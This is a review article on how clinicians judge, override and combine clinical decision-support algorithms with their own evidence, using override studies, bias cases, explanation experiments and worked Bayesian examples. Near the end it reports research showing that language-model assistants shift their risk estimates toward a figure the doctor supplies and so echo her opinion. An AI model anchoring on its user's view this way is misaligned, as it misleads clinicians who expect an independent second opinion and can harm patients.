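# Overriding Clinical Decision-Support Algorithms: Evidence, Judgment and Ethics Review

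## What decision-support algorithms do and what counts as an override

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific warnings, predictions or recommendations at the time of a decision. Hospitals and clinics usually build it into the electronic health record, where it runs when a doctor opens a chart, types a note or orders a drug. The clinician normally makes the final decision, and she overrides the software when she sees its output and decides not to do what it recommends. Some overrides protect a patient from a bad recommendation, while others happen because a tired doctor dismisses a warning she has barely read. Telling them apart requires knowing what the software advised, how often such advice is right, and what the clinician did next.

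### Kinds of system

The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote. When a doctor in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul orders 750 mg of the antibiotic levofloxacin, the ordering software checks the order against a commercial database of drug rules and may show a warning about the patient's kidney function. Other rules in the database concern age, allergy, dose and drug interactions. Each rule triggers a warning for every patient who meets its condition, regardless of the patient's other circumstances. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) counted 39,286 warnings of all types in the department against 374,133 medication orders, or about one for every ten orders.

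A risk score uses a published formula to turn a short list of facts about a person into a probability. QRISK3, which doctors in England use, estimates the chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Its American counterpart is a set of equations called PREVENT-ASCVD (ASCVD stands for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, the kind that comes from clogged arteries). The 2026 US guideline on blood lipids adopted these equations in place of an older set, as Khan and Eaton explain in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

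Machine-learning models also produce probabilities, but a computer fits the formula to thousands of past records, often with so many inputs that nobody can easily see why a given patient scored high. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a US study of 20,506 patients in which a model estimated which cancer patients were likely to die within months and prompted their clinicians to talk with them about what care they wanted. Documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

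Image readers are machine-learning models that take a picture as input. In breast screening, for example, the software marks regions of a mammogram that resemble tumours and attaches a suspicion score. A radiologist compares these with her own reading.

Language-model assistants work on the clinician's notes. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, built OpenAI's GPT-4o into its record system under the name AI Consult. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a version in which the clinician clicked a button to receive possible diagnoses, further tests and treatment suggestions. Version 2.0 analysed the notes during the visit without a click and displayed green for no issues, yellow for minor ones and red for critical concerns. It used only what the clinician had entered, including free text, so anything she had noticed but not typed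 was missing. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested version 2.0 in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, using a model several generations behind today's.

### Predictions and recommendations

An algorithm that predicts an 8% risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) has not yet recommended antibiotics. To get from the prediction to the recommendation, someone has to judge that treating 100 such patients, 92 of whom do not have sepsis, does more good than harm. Antibiotics cause allergic reactions and gut infections and breed resistance, while untreated sepsis can kill within hours. The treatment threshold is the probability above which the expected good outweighs the harm. It differs from one treatment to the next, and few clinicians would operate on an 8% suspicion if a quick scan could settle the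 diagnosis.

Statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, illustrate this judgment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, estimates in *More people could benefit from statins* that if 1,000 people with a ten-year risk of 5% take a statin, about 20 of them avoid heart disease or a stroke because of it. Without the drug, about 50 would fall ill. So about 30 fall ill despite taking it, and the other 950 take a tablet for years to prevent something that would not have happened to them in that time. Whether the benefit is worth it depends on how a person feels about tablets and about strokes, and NICE leaves the choice to the person. NICE's *Resource impact report* (2023) accordingly includes advice not to rule out a statin just because a QRISK3 score is under 10%, if the person has an informed preference for the drug or the doctor worries that the score is too low.

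American cardiologists use a different threshold, and their 2026 guideline lets doctors consider a statin from a ten-year risk of 3%. The pocket version, the American Heart Association's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), gives as a reason that benefit exceeded potential harm in trials at event rates of 3% and above. It also notes that the new equations give estimates 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, so 3% on the new scale selects about as many adults as 5% did on the old. A threshold therefore means little unless the reader knows which score it applies to.

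Researchers applied the 2018 and 2026 guidelines to the same national survey data from 10,383 people, and the American College of Cardiology reported the result in *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). Among adults without known arterial disease who were not taking lipid-lowering drugs, 26% qualified for statin consideration under the 2018 guideline and 41% under the 2026 guideline. The largest driver of the increase was a decision to look further ahead and recommend considering statins for people aged 30 to 59 whose 30-year risk is high even though their short-term risk is low.

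A clinician who departs from a recommendation may be disputing the algorithm's estimate or the trade-off behind the recommendation. She needs evidence about the patient to dispute the 8% estimate. If she accepts it but still withholds antibiotics, she needs to justify that decision by its harms and benefits or by the patient's wishes.

### Four measures of accuracy

Suppose a sepsis model scores 1,000 imaginary patients and assigns each of them one of three risks.

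| Predicted risk | Patients | With sepsis | Without sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 792 |
| 8% | 150 | 12 | 138 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The predictions in this table are perfectly calibrated. For example, of the 150 patients with a predicted risk of 8%, 12 (8%) have sepsis. If 24 of them had sepsis, the model would still rank the three groups in the right order, but a doctor who relied on the 8% figure would underestimate the risk by half.

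The other three measures need a cut-off. Say the hospital sets the alert to fire at 8% or above, which gives 200 alerts.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, here 32 of 40, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 792 of 960, or 82.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here only 32 of 200, or 16%.

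The positive predictive value is low, despite a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82.5%, because sepsis is rare in this group. A 17.5% false-alert rate among the 960 patients without sepsis produces far more alerts than an 80% detection rate among the 40 who have it. In an intensive care unit where 200 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 53%.

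The hospital could also raise the cut-off to 40%. Positive predictive value would increase to 40% and specificity to about 97%, but sensitivity would fall to 50%, and the alert would miss 20 patients with sepsis instead of 8. The model is the same at either cut-off, and the hospital's choice between them depends on whether it would rather have more false alarms or more missed cases.

### What the clinician did with the advice

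To override a recommendation, a clinician must have seen it and decided to act otherwise. A prediction can't be overridden until someone attaches an action to it. In *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) cover both software that recommends an action, such as a screening test, and software that warns against one the clinician has planned, such as prescribing a drug to which the patient is allergic. A doctor can therefore override the software by not ordering the test or by prescribing the drug anyway.

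Advice is often neither accepted nor overridden, and computer logs record these cases poorly. HL7, an organisation that writes data standards for health software, publishes *CDS Hooks*, a standard for connecting advice programs to health records. Under this standard, advice arrives as a "card", which the record system may or may not display. A clinician who sees the card and does nothing with it has ignored it. The record system does not report this to the advice program, partly because she might still act on the card later. It reports only cards that clinicians accepted or overrode, with or without a reason, so the advice program cannot distinguish advice that nobody saw from advice that somebody ignored. The Seoul drug warnings have a similar problem because they are lines of text that require no response, so a doctor who continues with the order may not have noticed them.

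Partial acceptance is hard to classify in a yes-or-no count of overrides. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate is 23% if partial acceptance counts as following the advice and about 80% if it counts as an override.

Postponed decisions make overrides even harder to count. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure in 15 US primary care clinics. It fired 1,243 times, and each time the doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit, or override it and pick a reason. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%), but in 650 of those cases the reason was "will repeat the blood pressure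 measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These doctors had not yet rejected the alert's advice. The alert appeared as they opened the chart, sometimes before they had met the patient. Counting only the other 92 cases as overrides lowers the rate to about 7% of alerts.

Samal and colleagues counted deferrals separately, while Boxwala and colleagues list "Defer" and "Snooze" among override reasons. It is more useful to treat a deferral as an open decision, which becomes an override if the doctor finally decides against the advice. But repeated deferrals at some point amount to a decision, and in 18 of the 182 deferrals the doctor deferred again at the next visit, sometimes over several visits.

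A recorded acceptance is no more reliable than a recorded refusal as a sign of what a doctor decided. Clicking "accept" in this trial only moved an order into a basket, and doctors went on to sign about a third of those orders. Doctors who saw the alert placed and signed matching orders more often than doctors for whom it ran silently in the background, 49.9% against 34.6%. Some of them had apparently dismissed the alert, thought about it, and then followed its recommendation through the ordinary ordering screen, which can be recorded as an override in a log of clicks. Conversely, doctors seem to have signed a prescription by mistake in four cases, and one patient found losartan, a blood-pressure drug, on a visit summary without ever having taken it.

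Doctors in Seoul often withdrew an order when a warning appeared and then entered the same order again. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if the doctor re-entered the order within 48 hours. Among 382 alerts, they found 200 overrides in the log and 355 by reviewing patients' records.

### Why an override rate does not measure care

In the imaginary hospital with 200 sepsis alerts, a doctor who knew which patients had sepsis would dismiss 168 alerts, an override rate of 84%, without making a mistake. A second doctor would have the same override rate if she dismissed all 32 correct alerts and 136 false ones, then treated the remaining 32 patients for a condition they do not have.

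Reviewers therefore judge the alert and the response separately. They apply stated criteria to the patient's record and call an override appropriate if they judge that it was clinically right. By that standard, 340 of the 355 overrides in Seoul were justified because the alert did not suit the patient, and 15 were not justified. In eight further cases both the alert and the doctor's response were inappropriate, which a count of overrides would miss. These numbers have limits, because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override, and their reviewers showed only fair agreement about the doctors' responses (a kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* found that between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, depending on the study and the type of alert.

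A high override rate may also point to a fault in the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a patient's home medicines and fires if they open the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. The only sensible response is to dismiss it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true alerts too. The override rate counts both kinds of dismissal, which is why *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides and at patient safety afterwards, and not to rely on a single rate.

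### A blood-pressure alert at the bedside

Suppose a 74-year-old woman has a systolic pressure of 152 in the clinic, and it was also high last year. When her doctor opens the chart, the kidney-disease alert recommends lisinopril, 5 mg. The patient says that clinics make her nervous and shows the doctor three weeks of home readings, nearly all in the 120s, none of which are in the record. The doctor decides against lisinopril. Doctors in the trial typed similar comments, such as "white coat syndrome" and "home BP excellent".

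She may well be right. But did the software lack the home readings, or did its designers leave them out on purpose? How much should readings from a notebook change the estimate when nobody has checked the cuff? If she makes the same exception for every patient who dislikes clinics, will her decisions turn out better than the rule's recommendations? What should happen if a kidney specialist disagrees with her, or if the patient would rather take the drug? And what should she write in the override box so that someone reading it a year later can tell whether she had a good reason?

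## Checking what the algorithm did and did not take into account

A clinician who finds a fault in an algorithm's advice can correct an input and run the tool again, rely on the output less than usual, or decide as if the tool had never run. The choice depends on the fault. Correcting a patient's mistyped weight takes seconds, and the new output may be good, but correcting inputs will not help if the developers trained the model to predict the wrong outcome.

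### The right patient and the right question

QRISK3 is meant for people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke. If a doctor enters the details of a man who has already had a heart attack, she may still get a percentage that looks like any other, but it is not a valid estimate of his risk and she should disregard it.

A tool can also suit the patient but predict something other than what the clinician needs to know. Suppose a model estimates the chance that a man on the ward will develop sepsis in the next six hours, and his doctor is deciding whether to send him home. A score of 1% is reassuring about sepsis in those six hours. She can believe it and still keep him in hospital, because it has no bearing on whether he can manage the stairs or whether his pain has some other cause.

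Cases just outside a tool's limits are harder to judge. If the developers tested a score on people up to the age of 84 and the patient is 85, discounting the score a little seems more sensible than throwing it away. If the patient is nine, the clinician should ignore it.

### Which inputs the tool used, and whether they are right

A clinician can check the algorithm's list of inputs to see which of the facts she knows are additional evidence. If a sepsis model has already used a patient's high lactate (a blood test that often rises in sepsis), a clinician who raises her estimate above the model's because of the lactate counts it twice.

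The case of the 74-year-old woman with three weeks of home blood-pressure readings shows why the reason for an omission matters. If the alert can use home measurements entered in the record, her doctor should enter them and rerun it. If it can't, the readings in her notebook are additional evidence that the doctor has to weigh without the alert's help. The designers may also have left home readings out on purpose, because they chose the treatment threshold for pressures measured in a clinic. Most people's pressure is somewhat lower at home, so home readings need a lower threshold. Readings in the 120s are low enough that the difference hardly matters, but an average of 138 would need more care.

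Penda Health's AI Consult, a language-model assistant, had only the clinician's notes as input. When a finding is missing from the input to such an assistant, the clinician can often fix the problem by typing it in and running the assistant again.

Inputs can also be wrong or out of date. If a patient's weight of 154 pounds is entered as 154 kilograms, any rule that doses by weight will recommend more than double the right dose. A kidney warning may rest on a blood test taken on Monday, when the patient was dehydrated, even though his kidneys have since recovered. It is more dangerous when Monday's test was normal and the kidneys have since failed, because no warning appears and nothing prompts the doctor to check the test's date. Clinicians naturally check the inputs when they dislike the output, so they can easily miss an error that produces an answer they like.

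Missing values warrant the same suspicion. Some models replace a missing test result with a typical value, so they score a patient whose lactate was never measured as if it were average. The doctor can order the test and rerun the model, or give the score less weight if she can't wait.

A nearly empty record is harder to handle, because there may be no single missing value to fill in. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with stroke, but they are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, and a model that relies on them may perform differently for people who use little. A man who has avoided doctors for 15 years may get a low score because nobody has examined him. His doctor should discount that score until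 she has taken a history and done some tests.

### Whether the data included patients like this one

If few people in a model's data resembled the patient, his score depends mainly on patterns in people unlike him. For instance, a fast pulse and a high white-cell count are common in healthy women in labour, but a sepsis model trained only on records from general wards could treat both as signs of infection. A midwife who sees repeated alerts for healthy women has good reason to set that model aside.

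Usually the failure is harder to see. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for each of 1,000 patients, and 100 of them have the outcome, so the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But if the outcome occurs in 81 of the 900 patients in a majority group (9%) and 19 of the 100 in a minority group (19%), the model underestimates the minority group's risk by almost half. No doctor could notice this from one patient.

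*Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks performed worse in populations of lower socioeconomic status. If the hospital knows the direction and rough size of the error, the clinician can adjust for it. If the hospital knows only that the data included few patients from the group, the clinician should give the output less weight, since the true risk could be higher or lower than predicted.

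### What outcome the tool predicts

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case of a tool predicting the wrong outcome, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". This program gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The health systems treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

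The records came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically referred patients to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination all reduce the care that Black patients receive. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

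To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatic group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors had a chance to correct the error, because the hospital gave them further information about each patient at or above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolment. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but even that seems to overstate the correction. Still, enrolment also depended on administrative rules,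 such as which practice a patient attended, so these figures do not reflect the doctors' judgment alone.

A doctor may notice this failure when a patient is plainly sicker than her score indicates. For example, a woman with diabetes, failing kidneys and uncontrolled blood pressure might have a middling score because she rarely gets to a specialist. All the inputs are accurate, so the doctor has none to correct. The doctor should not use the score to judge her need for care, though it may still be a fair estimate of what her care will cost next year.

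The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training method but predicted a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre. The national replication weakens the concern about relying on one centre, although it tested the same algorithm.

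Later work addressed the choice of outcome. The first stage of the bias checklist includes checking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that the algorithm would have passed a conventional validation, since cost is reliable and well measured. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes a different reform, in which medical societies have been removing race from clinical formulas. That would have changed nothing here, because this algorithm never used race.

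### Who chose the alert threshold

An alert can work as intended and still be a poor reason to treat. The 8% cut-off in the imaginary sepsis example may be sensible for asking a nurse to recheck the patient, but it is probably too low for starting antibiotics in every patient it flags. A doctor who knows only that the alert fired may act on a threshold that someone else, perhaps a vendor who has never seen her ward, chose for another purpose.

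Some thresholds reflect capacity. The care-management programme's automatic cut-off was a percentile, so it fixed the share of patients put forward, however sick they were overall. A patient at the 96th percentile missed the automatic list, but nobody had judged that she would not benefit.

A clinician can find the probability behind the alert and compare it with the treatment threshold for the recommended action. She can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. If the software shows no probability, she can use the alert's positive predictive value, provided the hospital has measured it.

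### Whether explanations help clinicians find errors

Some tools explain their output with a list of the most influential inputs or a heat map over a scan. In principle, doctors could use these explanations to do much of the checking. For example, if a pneumonia model relied on the part of a scan showing the patient's shoulder, a doctor should notice this from the heat map.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant was asked to judge the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, using symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Two cases had no AI input and served as a baseline. Six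 included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. One biased model predicted heart failure in overweight patients, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy against the 73.0% baseline |
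|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

With a biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI. The biased predictions mainly reduced specificity, meaning that participants diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness, and that the team had expected participants to notice.

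Participants in this online survey could not examine patients or order another test. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to experiments of this general kind because wrong advice in a real hospital might prompt a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient anyway. They add that clinicians can use explanations to discuss a decision with patients or justify it to colleagues. Both points are fair and bear on how much harm a wrong prediction does, but they give little reason to think that the explanations exposed the errors.

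Newer experiments are not much more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with heat maps added, but the gain from heat maps was not statistically significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on skin diagnosis that compared heat maps, similar images and plain-language explanations from a language model. Digital Health Insights reports that the explanations often made participants more confident whether or not the AI was right, although trained clinicians resisted wrong explanations much better than lay people did.

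*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it tested only correct advice. An explanation that persuades people to accept good advice may also persuade them to accept bad advice, which would increase automation bias. A heat map centred on the wrong part of the body is a good reason to set a prediction aside, but a plausible heat map is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

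### What takes a minute and what the hospital must do first

A clinician can check the patient, the question and the inputs herself by comparing them with the person in front of her. The other checks require records from many patients or documents that only the hospital and the vendor have.

| Check | Clinician, in about a minute | Hospital, before switching the tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and question | Compare the patient with the stated limits | Show the limits beside the output |
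| Inputs used | Look for the fact behind her doubt | Obtain the full list, and find out how the tool treats blanks |
| Current and correct | Look at dates, units and gaps | Test that the record system sends the right values |
| Similar patients | Read any warning about the patient's group | Measure calibration in each group locally |
| Outcome predicted | Read its definition | Decide whether it fits the intended use |
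| Alert threshold | Find the probability behind the alert | Record who chose the threshold, and for what action |

The hospital can do much of its share of the checking by running the tool on its own patients, without showing clinicians the predictions, and comparing those predictions with what happened. Researchers did a similar comparison for the Epic sepsis model only after many hospitals had adopted it. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed numerical method for routine bias checks. Small patient numbers also make the results imprecise. If 19 of 100 minority patients have the outcome, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 28%. A small hospital may need to pool its records with others before it can tell its doctors how far to adjust the tool's predictions.

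## Combining the algorithm's output with additional evidence

Suppose a doctor has made these checks and found no fault, but she has noticed something the model could not use. She has to work out how much this fact should change the model's estimate, and whether the new estimate still justifies treatment.

### Updating the probability

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in patients with a condition divided by its probability in patients without it. A finding with a ratio above 1 raises the probability of the condition, and one with a ratio below 1 lowers it. The ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability of having the condition divided by the probability of not having it. It can't multiply the probability, because a ratio of 3 would then turn a 40% risk into 120%.

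odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds converts them back to a probability. This is Bayes' rule in its simplest form. Doctors can avoid the arithmetic by using Fagan's nomogram, a chart that does both conversions graphically. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* uses it for a series of suspected heart attacks.

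A hypothetical 58-year-old man has a raised pulse and temperature two days after a knee replacement. A calibrated model estimates his risk of sepsis at 8%, and the software recommends antibiotics. The doctor finds that he has eaten his whole breakfast, but the model has no data on meals. Suppose that, among patients with scores like his, 15% of those with sepsis and 50% of those without it eat a full breakfast. The likelihood ratio is then 15/50, or 0.3.

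His odds before the finding are 8/92, or 0.087. Multiplied by 0.3 they become 0.026, which is a probability of about 2.5%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients with an 8% risk, 80 have sepsis, and 12 of those eat a full breakfast. Of the 920 without sepsis, 460 do. So 12 of the 472 patients who ate a full breakfast have sepsis, or 2.5%.

### The treatment threshold

The doctor can now compare 2.5% with the treatment threshold for antibiotics. Pauker and Kassirer worked out how to calculate such a threshold in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their method with two quantities. B, the net benefit, is how much better off a patient who has the disease is with treatment than without it. H is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have the disease.

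If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. It is worth giving when the gain is larger:

pB > (1 − p)H

p(H + B) > H

p > H/(H + B)

The last line is the treatment threshold. It depends only on the ratio of B to H, so clinicians don't need to measure either in absolute units. If the threshold for antibiotics is 5%, the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is 19 times the harm of treating a patient without it, because 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples that this ratio explains. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

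The model's estimate of 8% is above the 5% threshold and the doctor's estimate of 2.5% is below it, so the recommendation reverses. The model's estimate was right for patients with that score as a group, but the doctor has moved this patient into a smaller group with a lower risk.

If each needless course of antibiotics counts as one unit of harm and each treated case of sepsis as 19 units of benefit, treating all 1,000 patients gives a net benefit of 80 × 19 − 920, or 600 units. Treating only the 528 who did not finish breakfast gives 68 × 19 − 460, or 832 units. The exception is better on average, but it leaves 12 patients with sepsis untreated for the time being. A reviewer who saw only one of those 12 records might well call the override a mistake.

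B also depends on what care the man would receive if he were not treated now. Hourly checks by a nurse would remove many of the dangers of waiting, which would reduce the benefit of immediate antibiotics. If B fell from 19 units to 9, the threshold would rise to 10%, and even the model's estimate of 8% would be too low to justify treating him now.

Many doctors will be unable to put numbers on B and H. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability instead. At a probability p, treatment is justified only if failing to treat a patient who needs it is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as treating one who does not. Their example is a healthy 40-year-old woman who goes to the emergency department with chest pain and turns out to have bacteria in her urine, but no urinary symptoms. She has about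 a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so antibiotics make sense only if under-treating is about 16 times as bad as over-treating. Nixon and colleagues judge that it isn't, which is consistent with treatment guidelines. The figure for the man with the knee replacement was 11.5 before breakfast and is about 38 afterwards. A doctor who has no idea whether the true ratio is 15 or 25 may still be confident that it is less than 38.

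### How strong the finding has to be

The likelihood ratio that would bring a patient exactly to the threshold is the odds at the threshold divided by the odds from the model. For a threshold of 5% and an estimated risk of 8%, that is 0.0526/0.0870, or about 0.61. Any independent finding with a likelihood ratio below 0.61 would reverse the recommendation. If the model's estimate were higher, it would take a stronger finding to do so.

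| Model's risk | Risk after a finding with a ratio of 0.3 | Ratio needed to reach the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.9% | 0.82 |
| 8% | 2.5% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.21 |
| 40% | 16.7% | 0.08 |

A likelihood ratio of 0.61 means that a finding is about 1.7 times as common in patients without sepsis as in patients with it, and many ordinary observations could be that strong. A ratio of 0.08 requires a finding that is nearly 13 times as common in patients without sepsis, and very few bedside observations meet that standard. A full breakfast is therefore a good reason to override a score of 8% but not a score of 40%.

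The rule can also justify giving antibiotics when no alert fires. If the model gives a patient a 1% risk, a finding with a likelihood ratio above about 5.2 is enough.

Doctors often argue from the absence of a finding, such as "he has no chills", but this is usually weaker evidence than it sounds. Sensible Medicine's *Diagnostic Reasoning and the Accuracy of Findings*, by a textbook author, argues that a positive finding from the history or examination may establish a diagnosis, while the absence of a finding almost never rules one out. If, for example, 40% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it have shaking chills, the presence of chills has a likelihood ratio of 4. Their absence has a likelihood ratio of 60/90, or 0.67, which lowers the 8% risk only to 5.5% and does not change the recommendation.

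### Counting the same evidence twice

All of this assumes that the model has not already used the finding. Suppose the man's white-cell count is high, the model has already used it, and a textbook gives a high count a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A doctor who applies that ratio to the model's 8% gets 18%. If she then applies the breakfast finding, she gets 6.1% and treats him. If she had not counted the white-cell result twice, she would have reached 2.5% and withheld the drugs.

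In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a doctor who treats the software's advice as independent of her own information, even though both draw partly on the same evidence. When the overlap is small, she still does better with the advice than without it. At intermediate overlap, a weak algorithm makes her decisions worse, and only a strong one helps. When the overlap is large, either the doctor alone or the software alone always does better than the doctor with the software. These results come from a mathematical model and depend on the doctor never learning to correct for the overlap. But there is evidence that real doctors make the same error. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists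 gave the predictions too little weight and also ignored the dependence between the predictions and what they had seen themselves.

Doctors can avoid counting the same evidence twice by checking the model's list of inputs, but partial overlap is harder to handle. Feverish patients lose their appetite whether or not they have sepsis, and the model already has the man's temperature. His doctor therefore can't assume that a likelihood ratio of 0.3 from a study of all surgical patients holds among patients with scores like his. If 14% of such patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it eat a full breakfast, the ratio is 0.7, the risk falls only to 5.7%, and the man should have antibiotics after all.

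The correct ratio compares patients who have the same values for everything the model used. In *Improving prediction models with new markers*, Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016) estimated such ratios to add a newer marker, the Prostate Health Index, to a prostate cancer calculator that uses the blood protein PSA, prostate size and a rectal examination. Because PSA is part of the index, multiplying the calculator's odds by an ordinary ratio for the index would have counted PSA twice.

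Almost no bedside finding has a ratio worked out in this way, so a doctor normally has to move the published ratio closer to 1. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the finding follows the model's inputs. A simulation study, *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, found that a new risk factor tended to add less accuracy the more it correlated with a predictor already in the model, and that it added less when the model was already accurate. Similarly, *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that if two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive in people who tested negative on the first, so a second negative result is less reassuring than its published accuracy implies.

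Independence can be a reasonable assumption when someone has checked it. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* combined a smell test with questionnaires on sleep and mood. Before multiplying the likelihood ratios, the researchers checked for correlations between them, separately in people with and without the disease, and found coefficients between −0.03 and 0.07. Even so, adding the sleep questionnaire hardly improved on the smell test, which was already very good.

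Overlap is hardest to spot when the model's score already reflects the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who thinks a patient looks ill orders a lactate test, and some models treat the order itself as a sign of illness. If she then takes the higher score as support for her hunch, she is counting the hunch twice. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of an early version of the Epic sepsis model. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without, was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance. Leaving out those predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the drop doesn't precisely measure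 how much the model's performance depended on clinicians' suspicions. In a similar comparison, the AUROC of an updated version hardly changed, going from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

Language-model assistants can repeat a doctor's own opinion back to her more directly. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), researchers kept the evidence about each patient fixed and varied only an earlier estimate of the patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, from 10% to 90%. The models' new estimates moved with the number supplied, and a misleading number could make them less accurate. Some influence is reasonable, because an earlier estimate may contain information. But if a doctor tells a model that she puts the risk at about 50% and it answers 45%, that answer is not an independent second opinion.

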